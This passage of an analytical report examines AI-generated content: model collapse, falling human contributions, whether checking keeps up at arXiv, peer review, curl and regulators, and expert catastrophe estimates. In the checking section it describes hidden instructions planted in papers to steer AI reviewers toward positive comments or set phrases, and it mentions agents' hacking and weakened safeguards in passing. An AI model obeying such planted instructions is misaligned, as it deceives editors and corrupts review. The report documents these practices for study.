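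The decline also follows partly from an assumption that AI text is always worse than the average of the archive it learned from, however much the AI improves. The accuracy of AI answers equals the archive's quality multiplied by a score for the AI's skill, and the settings in all nine simulations cap that score at about 0.73. That may have been reasonable for early chatbots, but if AI could correct errors in an archive or add sound new results, more AI writing might raise the archive's quality.

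Nettasinghe and Zhao then fitted the growth equation to English Wikipedia for the 33 months before ChatGPT's release and the 33 months after. They estimate that the AI contribution rate rose from practically zero to 0.96, while the human rate fell from 0.70 to 0.22. The human rate measures how many new pages are associated with each active editor. The AI rate measures how many are associated with page views, which they use as a proxy for demand for AI, so neither rate is a share of articles.

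The fit doesn't use data on whether AI wrote a page, so any change that made new pages follow page views more closely than editor numbers would look like AI writing. Nettasinghe and Zhao describe the exercise as a proof of concept, not a causal test.

There is better evidence that people now contribute less to some sites. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, studied Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity had fallen by about 25% relative to similar sites where ChatGPT was less available or less useful. The votes that posts received hardly changed, and experienced users cut back about as much as beginners, so the decline was not limited to trivial questions.

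Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, found that activity declined at Stack Overflow but not in Reddit groups on the same subjects. They suggest that Reddit users also visit to socialize. If that is right, the sites most at risk are those that people visit only to get an answer.

A programmer who solves a problem with a chatbot may be better off, but the solution stays in a private conversation where other programmers can't find it. The AI company may be able to learn from it. Shumailov and colleagues expected records of people's real interactions with AI to become more valuable as AI text spread over the web. Companies' models will probably keep learning while the public archive goes out of date, which is close to the last scenario in the table.

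### Routes to catastrophe

A badly collapsed model would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe directly, because its developer would probably notice in testing and keep selling the previous version. The loss of rare knowledge is more worrying because it is easy to miss. If one test question in 10,000 concerned a rare disease, a model that got all of those questions wrong would score only 0.01 percentage points lower. Yet the start of a pandemic or an unusual fault in a nuclear reactor is the sort of case that seldom appears in training data.

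Developers can preserve older knowledge by keeping text from before 2022, which Schaeffer and colleagues say the leading companies already have. But that text can't describe a virus that emerges in 2028. For models to learn about such a virus, doctors and scientists need to keep publishing what they find, and developers need to be able to tell those reports from imitations.

Shared errors could also make an emergency worse. If hospitals in many countries consulted a few closely related models, one inherited flaw or planted falsehood could mislead them all at once. A second opinion from another chatbot would help less if both had learned from the same pages. People with independent expertise could still catch the mistake if there were enough of them and they had time to check.

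There is also an argument that model collapse would make the world safer. The dangers that worry AI companies most, such as cyberattacks, bioterrorism and loss of control, come from highly capable models, so they would arrive later if polluted data slowed progress. Someone who thinks superintelligent AI is the main existential risk might therefore welcome model collapse.

But collapse would not remove existing models. Criminals could keep using any they had downloaded, so the danger would stop growing but would not shrink. Worse training data can also damage a model's safeguards, not just its abilities. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) gave four models further training on posts from Twitter. One of them, Llama 3 8B, scored 57% on a set of science questions after training on short, very popular posts, compared with 72% after training on long, unpopular ones.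 Its risk score on a test of harmful requests was 61 out of 100 before the further training, 68 after the unpopular posts and 89 after the popular ones.

The experiment provides little evidence about AI slop, because people wrote the posts, the models were small, and even the unpopular posts weakened the safeguards. It does show that a model can become worse at reasoning and more willing to help with harmful requests at the same time. Such a model would be less useful to an expert planning a sophisticated attack, but might be more useful to an amateur who needed only simple instructions.

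For the accumulative version of the claim, the loss of human skill matters more than the loss of model quality because it is harder to reverse. A developer who finds that a new model is worse can go back to last year's data within weeks, but a country that has let its specialists retire without training successors would need many years to replace them.

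## Whether checking can keep up with production

Several scientific, software and government bodies have received far more material to check in recent years, and some have published numbers.

### Scientific papers and reviews

Researchers use the website arXiv to share papers before peer review, and volunteer moderators screen what arrives. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions roughly doubled over the first eight years, then doubled again in only two. The September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, about one for every four or five papers.

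On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, with no more than three active at a time. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, 4.4% more than in September. They had grown by an average of just under 3% a month over the previous two years, so the limit produced no obvious slowdown, though one month is a short test.

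Total submissions may also be the wrong thing to measure. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blames a fairly small share of authors who submit many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. As a result, good papers can wait days or weeks, according to Gault (2026) in 404 Media. If the limit stops those authors, waiting times could fall even while submissions rise. But the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to every author, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting.

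The added papers vary in quality. arXiv allows authors to use AI if they disclose it, and AI speeds up some research. But moderators are seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope", more studies sliced into several papers, and more dense AI-written text. Nobody has published a count of the worthless ones.

The October limit followed several other restrictions. In late 2025 arXiv stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author. In May it announced one-year bans for people who submit unchecked AI output. A ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as invented references or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in real numbers (CERN Courier (2026)), so authors can avoid one by proofreading. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban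 on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) also reports doubts that arXiv's staff can enforce the ban on this scale.

SocArXiv, a smaller site for social science, went further and turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), says it did this to relieve moderators and give them time to write a policy.

Peer reviewers have more papers to read and, like the people writing those papers, are using AI. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, received about 11,600 papers for its 2025 meeting and about 19,500 for 2026. Pangram, which sells AI-detection software, classed 21% of the roughly 76,000 reviews of the 2026 papers as fully AI-generated. Liang and colleagues estimated that AI wrote or substantially changed about 11% of the sentences in ICLR's 2024 reviews.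 The two figures measure different things, but together they suggest that many reviewers have gone from polishing their reviews with AI to having AI write them.

In 2026, the organisers of another conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning, hid instructions in the papers' files telling any language model that read them to use particular phrases in its review. They caught about 500 reviewers using AI after agreeing not to, and rejected the papers those reviewers had submitted. The method works well only once, because reviewers who know about it can remove the hidden text.

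### From bad bug reports to good ones

The most detailed record comes from curl, a free program and code library for moving data over the internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has 30 billion installations, including in phones, cars and medical devices. For more than six years, the project ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit).

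By mid-2025, about a fifth of the security reports sent to the curl project were AI slop, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025). The AI reports described crashes that had not happened in functions that did not exist. Many reports apparently written by people were no better, and only about 5% of all reports identified a real vulnerability. The security team had seven members, and several of them usually spent hours or days assessing each report (Stenberg, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, 2025).

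The project first tried simple remedies. It asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. It banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little, according to the Linux news site LWN. On 1 February 2026 the project ended the payments.

| Period | Reports received | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | The project's response |
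|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% | Asked about AI use, banned and shamed offenders |
| April 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% | Had ended payments in February |
| May 2026 | More than 1 a day | Not published | Closed to reports for the whole of July |
| Late October 2026 | About 10 a day at the peak | Not published | Began handling minor flaws in public |

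The slop then almost disappeared, but the number of reports kept rising. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, says nearly every report now involves AI and most are very good. Better models are a more plausible main cause of this improvement than the end of payments. More than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they had seen the same change, and they are unlikely to have all altered their rewards at once.

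When the team received two reports a week and 5% were genuine, it had a real vulnerability to fix about every ten weeks. From the start of 2026 to mid-November, it confirmed 81 vulnerabilities, or nearly two a week. Another 43% or so of reports described ordinary bugs. Counting both, well over half of the reports described something worth fixing.

Better reports are harder to cope with than slop. Stenberg's October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), note that they take longer to assess and rarely include a fix. The team can quickly dismiss an invented crash, but it has to work through a plausible one. Ignoring the reports, as some critics of AI have urged, would leave real holes open and users exposed, Stenberg argues in *ignore the slop* (2026).

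In a May post that the programmer Willison (2026) quotes, Stenberg wrote that he was working more than ever and that his wife had raised concerns about his hours. The curl project accepted no vulnerability reports between 1 July and 3 August and delayed its next release by two weeks to leave time for whatever had piled up (Stenberg's *curl summer of bliss* (2026)). The break may have been necessary, but attackers with the same AI tools could keep working during it.

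In October the curl project decided to handle all but the most serious flaws in public, where outsiders could help assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, admits that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix. He sees no way to avoid this risk and describes the change as a survival strategy.

### Comments from the public

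Narayanan argues that effort used to act as a filter in 50 kinds of communication, including the public comments that American agencies usually have to invite before they change a regulation. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, tested how easily machine-written comments could get through. He used GPT-2, a very weak model by later standards, to write 1,001 comments on Idaho's plan to change its Medicaid health programme. The federal website accepted them all, and they made up 55% of the 1,810 comments it received. People whom Weiss asked to pick out the machine-written comments did no better than chance. He then told the agency what he had done and asked it to discard his comments.

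Large-scale fakery was possible without AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies was responsible for about 8.5 million of them, and one college student who opposed the repeal was responsible for more than 7 million. By the time three marketing firms paid $4.4 million in penalties, four years after the comments arrived, the commission had long since repealed the rule.

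In 2025, the air-quality regulator for the Los Angeles area received more than 20,000 comments opposing a plan to discourage gas heaters. The comments were sent through a company that advertises AI-powered campaigning, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. Some of the people staff contacted said they had not written the comments submitted in their names. The board rejected the plan seven to five. It is not known whether the comments changed any votes, because the plan also had many genuine opponents.

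Mass-produced comments are often relevant and may make a good point, but they give a false impression of how many people hold the view. Federal agencies are supposed to answer the arguments rather than count the senders. An agency that does this can group a million similar comments and reply once. Elected boards are more vulnerable because their members want to know how many residents are angry.

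### Filters, limits and fees

Judging by email, checking may be able to keep up with mass production. Spam still makes up nearly half of all email by some estimates, but Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of it. Filters use the sender's record as well as the content of the message, and in 2024 Google began to require anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to prove which domain the messages came from. Unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65%.

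Email is easier to check than most of the other cases because users label billions of spam messages, which filters can learn from, and because most filtering mistakes do little harm. Journals and software projects don't have billions of labelled examples, and a journal that wrongly rejects an important paper, or a project that discards a report of a serious flaw, does much more harm.

Charging senders is another way to discourage mass submissions. In 2026 the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence introduced a fee of $100 per paper, but waived it for any paper whose authors had no other submission. Someone who submits 20 papers therefore pays $2,000. Ending a bug bounty also discourages long-shot reports, because there is no longer a prize to win. Fees do little to deter senders with money, such as the broadband companies in 2017.

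Limiting the number of submissions is simpler. Besides arXiv's limit of two papers a month, curl now lets each contributor have only two proposed code changes open at once, whether or not they use AI (Stenberg's newsletter of 24 October 2026). Both rules depend on knowing who the sender is. If new accounts are free, as the banned curl reporters found, one person can get around the limit by opening several.

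### Labels and platform rules

Provenance systems are meant to prove where a file came from. Content Credentials, the best-known standard, attaches a signed record of the camera or program that made the file and of later edits. The weak point is getting that record to viewers. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with such a record to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin, and they had to open the description to see it.

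Even a perfect system for attaching signed records of origin to pictures would leave most pictures without one for years, because older cameras don't add them and anyone can strip them out. The system can confirm that a news agency's photograph is what the agency claims, but it can't show that an unsigned photograph is fake, since a witness in a dictatorship, for example, may have good reason not to sign.

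Some platforms have limited the reach of AI material without removing it. The music service Deezer received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025 and about 50,000 a day by November, a third of all new music sent to it. It labels these tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations. In mid-2025 they accounted for only about 0.5% of listening, and Deezer judged that up to 70% of that came from bots playing tracks to collect royalties.

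Deezer can recognise the output of the main music generators, and it has no reason to promote the tracks. The decision is less clear for video and social platforms, because some AI-generated clips are popular and earn them money. Weedon and colleagues add that many platforms had already cut their moderation teams. But much slop is made to earn advertising revenue, so a platform can discourage it by refusing to pay for it, without deciding whether to allow it.

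### Using AI to check

At ICLR 2025, Thakkar and colleagues ran a randomised trial covering more than 20,000 reviews, in which an AI system privately suggested improvements to reviewers whose comments were vague or mistaken. Reviewers decided whether to make changes, and 27% of those who received suggestions revised their reviews. In blind comparisons, human judges preferred the revised versions.

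The results were worse when an AI system did the checking. In November 2026 OSS-Scanner, a free Anthropic service that looks for security flaws in widely used software, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*, 2026). The curl team confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs at all. The remaining report was backwards, and applying its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described (Stenberg).

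Of the 45 findings, 41 were real bugs of some kind, but the scanner was poor at identifying which ones mattered. It made checking the code much faster, but it also gave the people who review reports another 45 to read. A scanner like this reduces the verification gap only if it also does some of the sorting of reports, or if the project gets more staff.

### Questions with clear answers

Checking has become much faster in mathematics. A human referee can take months over a long proof and still miss a gap. Mathematicians can instead write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program then tests whether each step follows from the ones before. The program is as reliable on the last step as on the first, and the result doesn't depend on the author's reputation or on whether the author is a person or an AI. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum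 Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions.

A committee of five outside experts still had to examine the result, which it accepted in November. Its report, by Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof, a fault Lean cannot detect. Someone also has to confirm that a formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, because a program will certify a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

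AI forecasters have also improved quickly. On questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, according to Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) for the forecasting site Metaculus. The gap was similarly small in the previous round, but a year before that round it was 20 points. A fast, cheap forecaster could help an overloaded office by estimating which alarming reports most deserve a person's attention.

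Both advances depend on questions with clear answers. A proof passes or fails. A forecasting question has a deadline and a rule for settling it, so developers can score the bots' forecasts and use the scores to improve the bots. There is no such test for whether a paper is too thin to publish. A forecast about a breaking crisis is eventually settled, but perhaps only after officials have acted.

AI has made one part of checking curl's bug reports easier. AI-assisted reporters now usually supply a small program that triggers the fault, so the team can run it and see whether the crash is real. Writing that program used to be among the hardest parts of preparing a report. But many of the faults arise only from bizarre combinations of options that no real application would use. Deciding whether such a fault endangers anyone still takes an experienced person, and Stenberg, curl's lead developer,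 finds AI systems poor at it, as many human reporters are.

### What adapting costs

Most of these defences disadvantage people without connections. A student at an unknown university may struggle to find an established arXiv author to endorse a first paper, while a spammer may have a friend who is willing to do it. Relying on reputation also protects insiders from scrutiny that their work may need.

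Limits can slow good work too. Avasthi (2026) complains that arXiv has tied the pace of science to its volunteers' spare hours, when a researcher with AI tools may go from a question to a result in days. Rejected papers count towards the monthly limit, so authors can lose a submission to a moderator's mistake as well as their own. arXiv can answer that an unlimited queue delays everyone, but the objection is a good one if many of the extra papers turn out to be sound.

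AI checkers have a different problem, because they may miss the same errors as the models that write the content. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of many language models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies.

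Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 100 reports a model writes contain errors. An independent checker that misses one bad report in ten lets one through. A checker that shares the model's blind spots and misses six in ten lets six through. An editor who saw that two such checkers had approved a report might trust it more than it deserved.

Senders can also try to manipulate the AI that checks their content. In 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 papers on arXiv with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give only positive comments. A human reader would not have seen the instructions or followed them.

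### Institutions that guard against catastrophe

Checking is keeping up with production in email and on music services, where filters are reliable and mistakes do little harm, and it has moved ahead in the parts of mathematics that people can write formally. It is behind at arXiv and in academic peer review. The resulting delays are harmful, but they would seldom turn an emergency into a catastrophe. They might during a pandemic, since doctors in 2020 learned a great deal from papers that had not yet passed review, but a repository could respond by moving papers about the disease to the front of the queue.

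Disease surveillance looks more exposed. The World Health Organization scans news and other public sources, picks out thousands of possible warning signs a month, follows up a few hundred and investigates about 30. ProMED, a reporting service run by specialists, drew partly on Chinese social media posts when it alerted doctors abroad to the outbreak in Wuhan on 30 December 2019. Fabricated outbreak stories could slow both systems, but there is no published evidence that they have. ProMED's most visible recent crisis was a dispute over unpaid wages in 2023, when many of its moderators stopped work.

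Software security is the clearest case of an institution that matters for catastrophe and is falling behind, and the strain extends beyond curl. The public catalogue of known software flaws grew by about 18,000 entries in 2020 and about 48,000 in 2025, though much of that growth came from more organisations reporting flaws, not from AI. Many essential software projects have only a few maintainers. Those of Mbed TLS, a library that encrypts internet connections, will all stop work on it in April 2027, and Stenberg doubts that a new team will appear in time (Stenberg's newsletter of 16 October 2026). They gave no reason, so there is no basis for blaming AI, but few experts are available to replace them.

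An overloaded security team could contribute to a disaster by leaving a serious flaw unfixed. The White House estimated that the NotPetya attack of 2017 caused $10 billion in damage, a tenth of the survey's threshold for catastrophe. The attack spread partly through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed more than three months earlier. Faster checking would not have protected the many victims who had not installed the update.

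This danger comes from the discovery of real flaws and has little to do with slop. In 2025, when many of the reports curl received were worthless, the team lost time but had few real flaws to fix. In 2026, more capable models found real flaws faster than people could assess them, and anyone, including criminals, could run those models. The same discoveries make the software safer once users install the fixes. Stenberg mentions that discoveries may plateau within a few years as the easier flaws run out, but developers keep introducing new flaws as they add features and make repairs.

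## How likely experts think catastrophe is, and what their numbers mean

No catastrophe has yet followed from AI-generated content, so researchers have no past cases from which to calculate its probability, and every published probability is a judgement. The most detailed judgements come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the expert survey with the threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists how much harm 24 kinds of AI risk would do between 2025 and 2030.

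### The survey of 272 experts

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. They ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The answers predate the 2026 war with Iran and the hacking by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who gave 12 points to the top level was estimating a 12% chance of catastrophe. Experts did this for two scenarios. The first, business as usual, assumed that governments and organisations would add no new measures against AI risks. The second assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce them.

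Under business as usual, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from false or misleading information at 12.8% on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.9% to 18.1%. That is about 2.7% a year if the risk is the same every year. For dangerous capabilities, such as skill at designing weapons or deceiving people, the average was 21.5%. With mitigations, the averages fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities and 7% for false information, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

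Two other categories are relevant to AI-generated content. "Loss of consensus reality" is the risk that personalised AI misinformation leaves people without a shared set of facts. "Disinformation and influence" covers deliberate campaigns, but also surveillance and censorship. With mitigations, all 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, and only five stayed above 10%. These two were not among the five, so both must be between 5% and 10%.

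Without mitigations, the estimates for these risks must be higher, but probably not above about 18%, because mitigations lowered the estimated chance of catastrophe by more than 8 percentage points only for risks outside this group.

| Risk | Experts who claimed expertise | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or misleading information | 71 | 12.8% | 7% |
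| Loss of consensus reality | 112 | Roughly 5–18% (inferred) | 5–10% (inferred) |
| Disinformation and influence | 96 | Roughly 5–18% (inferred) | 5–10% (inferred) |
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |

Saeri and colleagues list false information among the five most severe risks, ranked by average severity across all five levels. It scored 3.44 out of 5, close to the 3.49 for dangerous capabilities. The experts expected false information to do a lot of harm short of catastrophe. But when the risks are ranked only by chance of catastrophe, it comes eighth at best, behind risks such as misaligned AI and environmental harm, each at about 17%.

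The researchers also asked all the experts to pick the three risks that worried them most. Of these experts, 22.1% chose disinformation and influence, and 21.6% chose loss of consensus reality, the same share as chose dangerous capabilities. These percentages don't measure how likely a catastrophe is.

### The experts' reasons

According to their written comments, some experts reached high estimates by adding up ordinary losses. One noted that scams already cost Australia about $10 billion a year, and thought the worldwide total was far above the "catastrophic $20B level", a figure apparently reached by dividing the $100 billion threshold by five years. On that reading, many small frauds would together count as a catastrophe. The same expert argued that a viral falsehood about a country's trade balance could lead to tariffs worth trillions of dollars.

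Another expert's reasoning was close to that of defenders of the risk-factor version: "Without consensus reality, you can't have functioning markets, democracies, or international law." This expert thought the real harm would be losing the coordination that prevents still larger disasters. But the expert also counted the war in Ukraine, trade wars and deaths during covid-19 as harms from disagreement. All of these had other causes, and violent disagreement existed long before language models.

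On disinformation, one expert gave almost no probability to the two lowest levels of harm because AI-assisted campaigns in Russia and Ukraine had already caused deaths. That is a reason to expect serious harm, but the survey classes up to 99 deaths as only "substantial", two levels below catastrophic. Another expert thought AI was overwhelmingly likely to undermine elections and that transparency rules and limits on access would help a great deal.

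One of the doubters expected the additional harm from misinformation to have "a ceiling", because people already know little about many subjects and pick up falsehoods from television. Simon and Altay make a similar argument about elections.

One expert, rating a different risk (AI that works worse for some groups than for others), asked whether to count all the harm in which AI plays a part or only the harm that would not have happened without it. That question matters most here because only the second amount measures how much AI content adds to the danger. The comments suggest that some experts were estimating all the harm in which AI plays a part.

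### What counts as a catastrophe

The survey defines catastrophe very broadly. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, publishes the full scale, which covers ten kinds of harm. Experts had to rate each risk by the highest level it reached on any of the ten, so a risk could count as catastrophic without killing anyone.

The threshold for financial loss is much easier to reach than the one for deaths. The scale describes catastrophic financial loss as "economic collapse", but its $100 billion threshold is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion and raised it after a pilot test, because some existing harms cost more than that.

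The intangible harms are a bigger problem for an argument about information. One description of catastrophe is a "global breakdown of truth and trust", with people unable to tell what is true. An expert who expected that, and no deaths, could properly have called it catastrophic. The estimates for the information risks therefore mix the chance that information will degrade very badly with the chance that this will lead to some further disaster, and the total doesn't show how likely the second step is.

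The categories don't match slop either. Saeri and colleagues define false information as errors that AI systems produce or spread inadvertently, such as a chatbot's wrong medical advice. This definition excludes slop that is accurate but worthless, and it includes dangerous mistakes in careful answers that aren't slop. A content farm's invented news story could count as false information, disinformation or fraud, depending on what the farm's owner intended.

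Because of this overlap, adding the percentages together can count the same disaster more than once. For example, if an AI company rushed out a model that helped someone make a biological weapon, the resulting disaster could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but only 10% if they all described the same event. The researchers did not estimate the combined chance, and they warn readers against inferring that it is high.

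### Who answered, and how far they agreed

Experts estimated the severity only of risks in their own field, which is reasonable because a specialist in data centres may know little about propaganda. But people often choose a field because it worries them, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may be more alarmed than others. Because different people rated different risks, part of the gap between 12.8% and 21.5% may come from differences between the experts. About 79% of the panel worked in Europe or North America.

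The confidence interval doesn't correct for any of this, because it shows only how much the average might have varied with a different sample of similar experts. If all of them shared a mistake, the interval could be wrong even if it were narrow.

An average can also hide strong disagreement. If 10 of the 71 experts on false information had said 70% and the other 61 had said 3.4%, the average would still have been 12.8%. This split is invented, but Saeri and colleagues do report that experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, more than they did about the middle of the scale.

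The estimates that assume mitigations are even vaguer, because the researchers deliberately described those measures only briefly. One expert may have imagined labels on AI images and another a new regulator.

### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower numbers. The best known is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which specialists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to persuade one another. Saeri and colleagues report tournament forecasts of between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030.

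Those forecasts used a far stricter threshold of about 800 million deaths, a tenth of humanity. They also covered the risk from AI as a whole, and false information could account for only part of it.

The different thresholds could explain most of the gap. If, for illustration, disasters became five times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths, one that killed 800 million people would be roughly 100 times rarer than one that killed a million. A 12.8% chance of the smaller disaster would then imply about a 0.12% chance of the larger one, which is within the tournament range. The real relationship is unknown, and much of the 12.8% may reflect financial losses or lost trust instead of deaths.

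Some of the gap may also come from differences between the forecasters. Specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher odds than superforecasters do, and Saeri and colleagues accept that their panel may be less well calibrated. (A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten.) But superforecasters earned their reputations on questions whose answers were known within months or a few years, and nobody has a track record on events that almost never happen.

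Saeri and colleagues also compared their results with a Metaculus question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. They found the two broadly consistent "within an order of magnitude", or a factor of ten. This is a weak check, because a factor of ten either side of 12.8% covers the range from 1.3% to 100%.

### A ranking and a symbolic clock

Two other well-known warnings mention misinformation, but neither gives a probability. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* ranks misinformation and disinformation fifth among the risks for 2026, second over the next two years and fourth over the next ten. The rankings come from a survey of more than 1,300 people about 33 risks. For 2026, each respondent chose one top risk, and 7% chose misinformation and disinformation. For the longer periods, the ranking reflects how severe respondents thought each risk would be.

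Misinformation ranked first among risks over the next two years in the 2025 survey of more than 900 experts, policymakers and business leaders, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute. It fell to second in 2026 because conflict over trade and sanctions rose eight places to first. Respondents may have been just as worried about misinformation as before, since a risk's rank also depends on how they rate the other risks.

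The misinformation category also includes false information that people produce without AI. Respondents ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" separately, at 30th over two years but fifth over ten. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents may see AI's near-term dangers as part of other risks, including misinformation and war. It also argues that misinformation weakens the response to crises, but a severity ranking can't measure how much.

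The Doomsday Clock is even less of a measurement. Midnight stands for global catastrophe, and the Science and Security Board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists chooses the time each year after consulting a group of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. The Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) announced the current setting on 27 January. This is the closest the clock has ever been to midnight, down from 89 seconds the year before.

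UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) reports that the board thought several threats had worsened, including AI, disinformation, expiring nuclear treaties and climate change. The board's longer section on technology, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026), mentions concern about the accuracy of language models as they spread into critical processes.

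The board does not say how many of the four seconds the Doomsday Clock lost were due to disinformation, and the question would make little sense because the seconds don't correspond to any unit of risk. During the Cuban missile crisis the clock stood at seven minutes to midnight, about five times as far from midnight as it is now, but that does not mean the danger is now five times as great.

### How to reason about a risk factor

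None of these sources separates risk factors from the disasters they make more likely or worse. The survey puts the chance that competitive dynamics will cause a catastrophe at 16.6%, but a race between AI companies doesn't kill people directly. Peter Slattery, who co-wrote the study, described the race to MIT Sloan as "an instrumental risk that creates other risks".

For degraded information, a better approach is to start with a particular catastrophe and estimate how much the degradation changes its chance. Suppose that some catastrophe, perhaps a severe pandemic, has a 1% chance of happening in any year. Multiply that chance by *m*, the effect of degraded information. Then

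chance within ten years = 1 − (1 − 0.01 × *m*)¹⁰

All the numbers in this example are invented. If degraded information has no effect, *m* is 1 and the ten-year chance is about 9.6%. If it raises the yearly chance by a tenth, *m* is 1.1 and the ten-year chance is about 10.5%. The table also shows how many extra deaths to expect on average if the catastrophe would kill 10 million people.

| Multiplier *m* | Yearly chance | Chance within ten years | Extra expected deaths over ten years |
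|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9.6% | 0 |
| 1.01 | 1.01% | 9.7% | About 9,000 |
| 1.1 | 1.1% | 10.5% | About 91,000 |
| 1.5 | 1.5% | 14.0% | About 450,000 |
| 2 | 2% | 18.3% | About 870,000 |

A rise of less than one percentage point would still mean 91,000 expected deaths, enough to make degraded information a major public danger. The rise would also be very hard to detect, because if the pandemic came, nobody could tell whether it would have happened anyway.

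Degraded information could affect several dangers at once. With three independent catastrophes, each with a 1% yearly chance, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 26%. If *m* is 1.1 for all three, it rises to about 28%. Bad information might also make a pandemic deadlier without changing its likelihood. In the example, a tenth more deaths per pandemic would add about 96,000 expected deaths, slightly more than a tenth more yearly risk would add.

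The multiplier could even be below 1. AI systems also help people forecast events, translate warnings and check claims, and if these benefits outweighed the damage, AI would make the catastrophe less likely.

### What could bound the multiplier

No study has measured *m* for any catastrophe, and counting catastrophes will never be enough to measure it. At 1% a year, we would expect 100 catastrophes in 10,000 years, and at 1.1% we would expect 110. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of ten.

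Researchers could instead estimate the parts of *m* from crises that did not become catastrophes. Let *s* be the share of crises in which false content reaches the people making decisions, and let *r* be how many times more likely such a crisis then is to end in catastrophe. If the crises are otherwise equally dangerous,

*m* = 1 + *s* × (*r* − 1)

If false content reaches decision-makers in a fifth of crises and makes catastrophe half as likely again in those, *m* is 1.1.

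Historians could help estimate *s* by reviewing recent crises, including nuclear near misses, and recording whether a fake reached an official, whether the official believed it and whether it changed a decision. If false content had reached decision-makers in none of 60 comparable crises, the true share would probably be below about 5%. Even if such content tripled the danger whenever it got through, *m* would then be no more than about 1.1. But governments keep many of the relevant records secret for decades, and the share could be higher in future crises if fakes improve.

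Researchers could use war games to gather evidence about *r* by giving fakes to a randomly chosen half of the teams and comparing how often each half escalated. If 10% of teams escalated without fakes and 15% with them, a study would need nearly 700 teams in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Players also know that nobody will die, so the results would be better evidence of how the effect of fakes compares with that of other pressures, such as a shorter deadline, than of how often real leaders would escalate.

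Smaller emergencies are common enough to study directly. Bank regulators could compare withdrawals at banks that were the subject of false rumours with those at similar banks that were not. Health agencies could check whether outbreaks last longer where people see more AI-generated falsehoods about the disease, although those places may also have weaker health services. If a platform introduced a new filter in some regions before others, researchers could make a fairer comparison.

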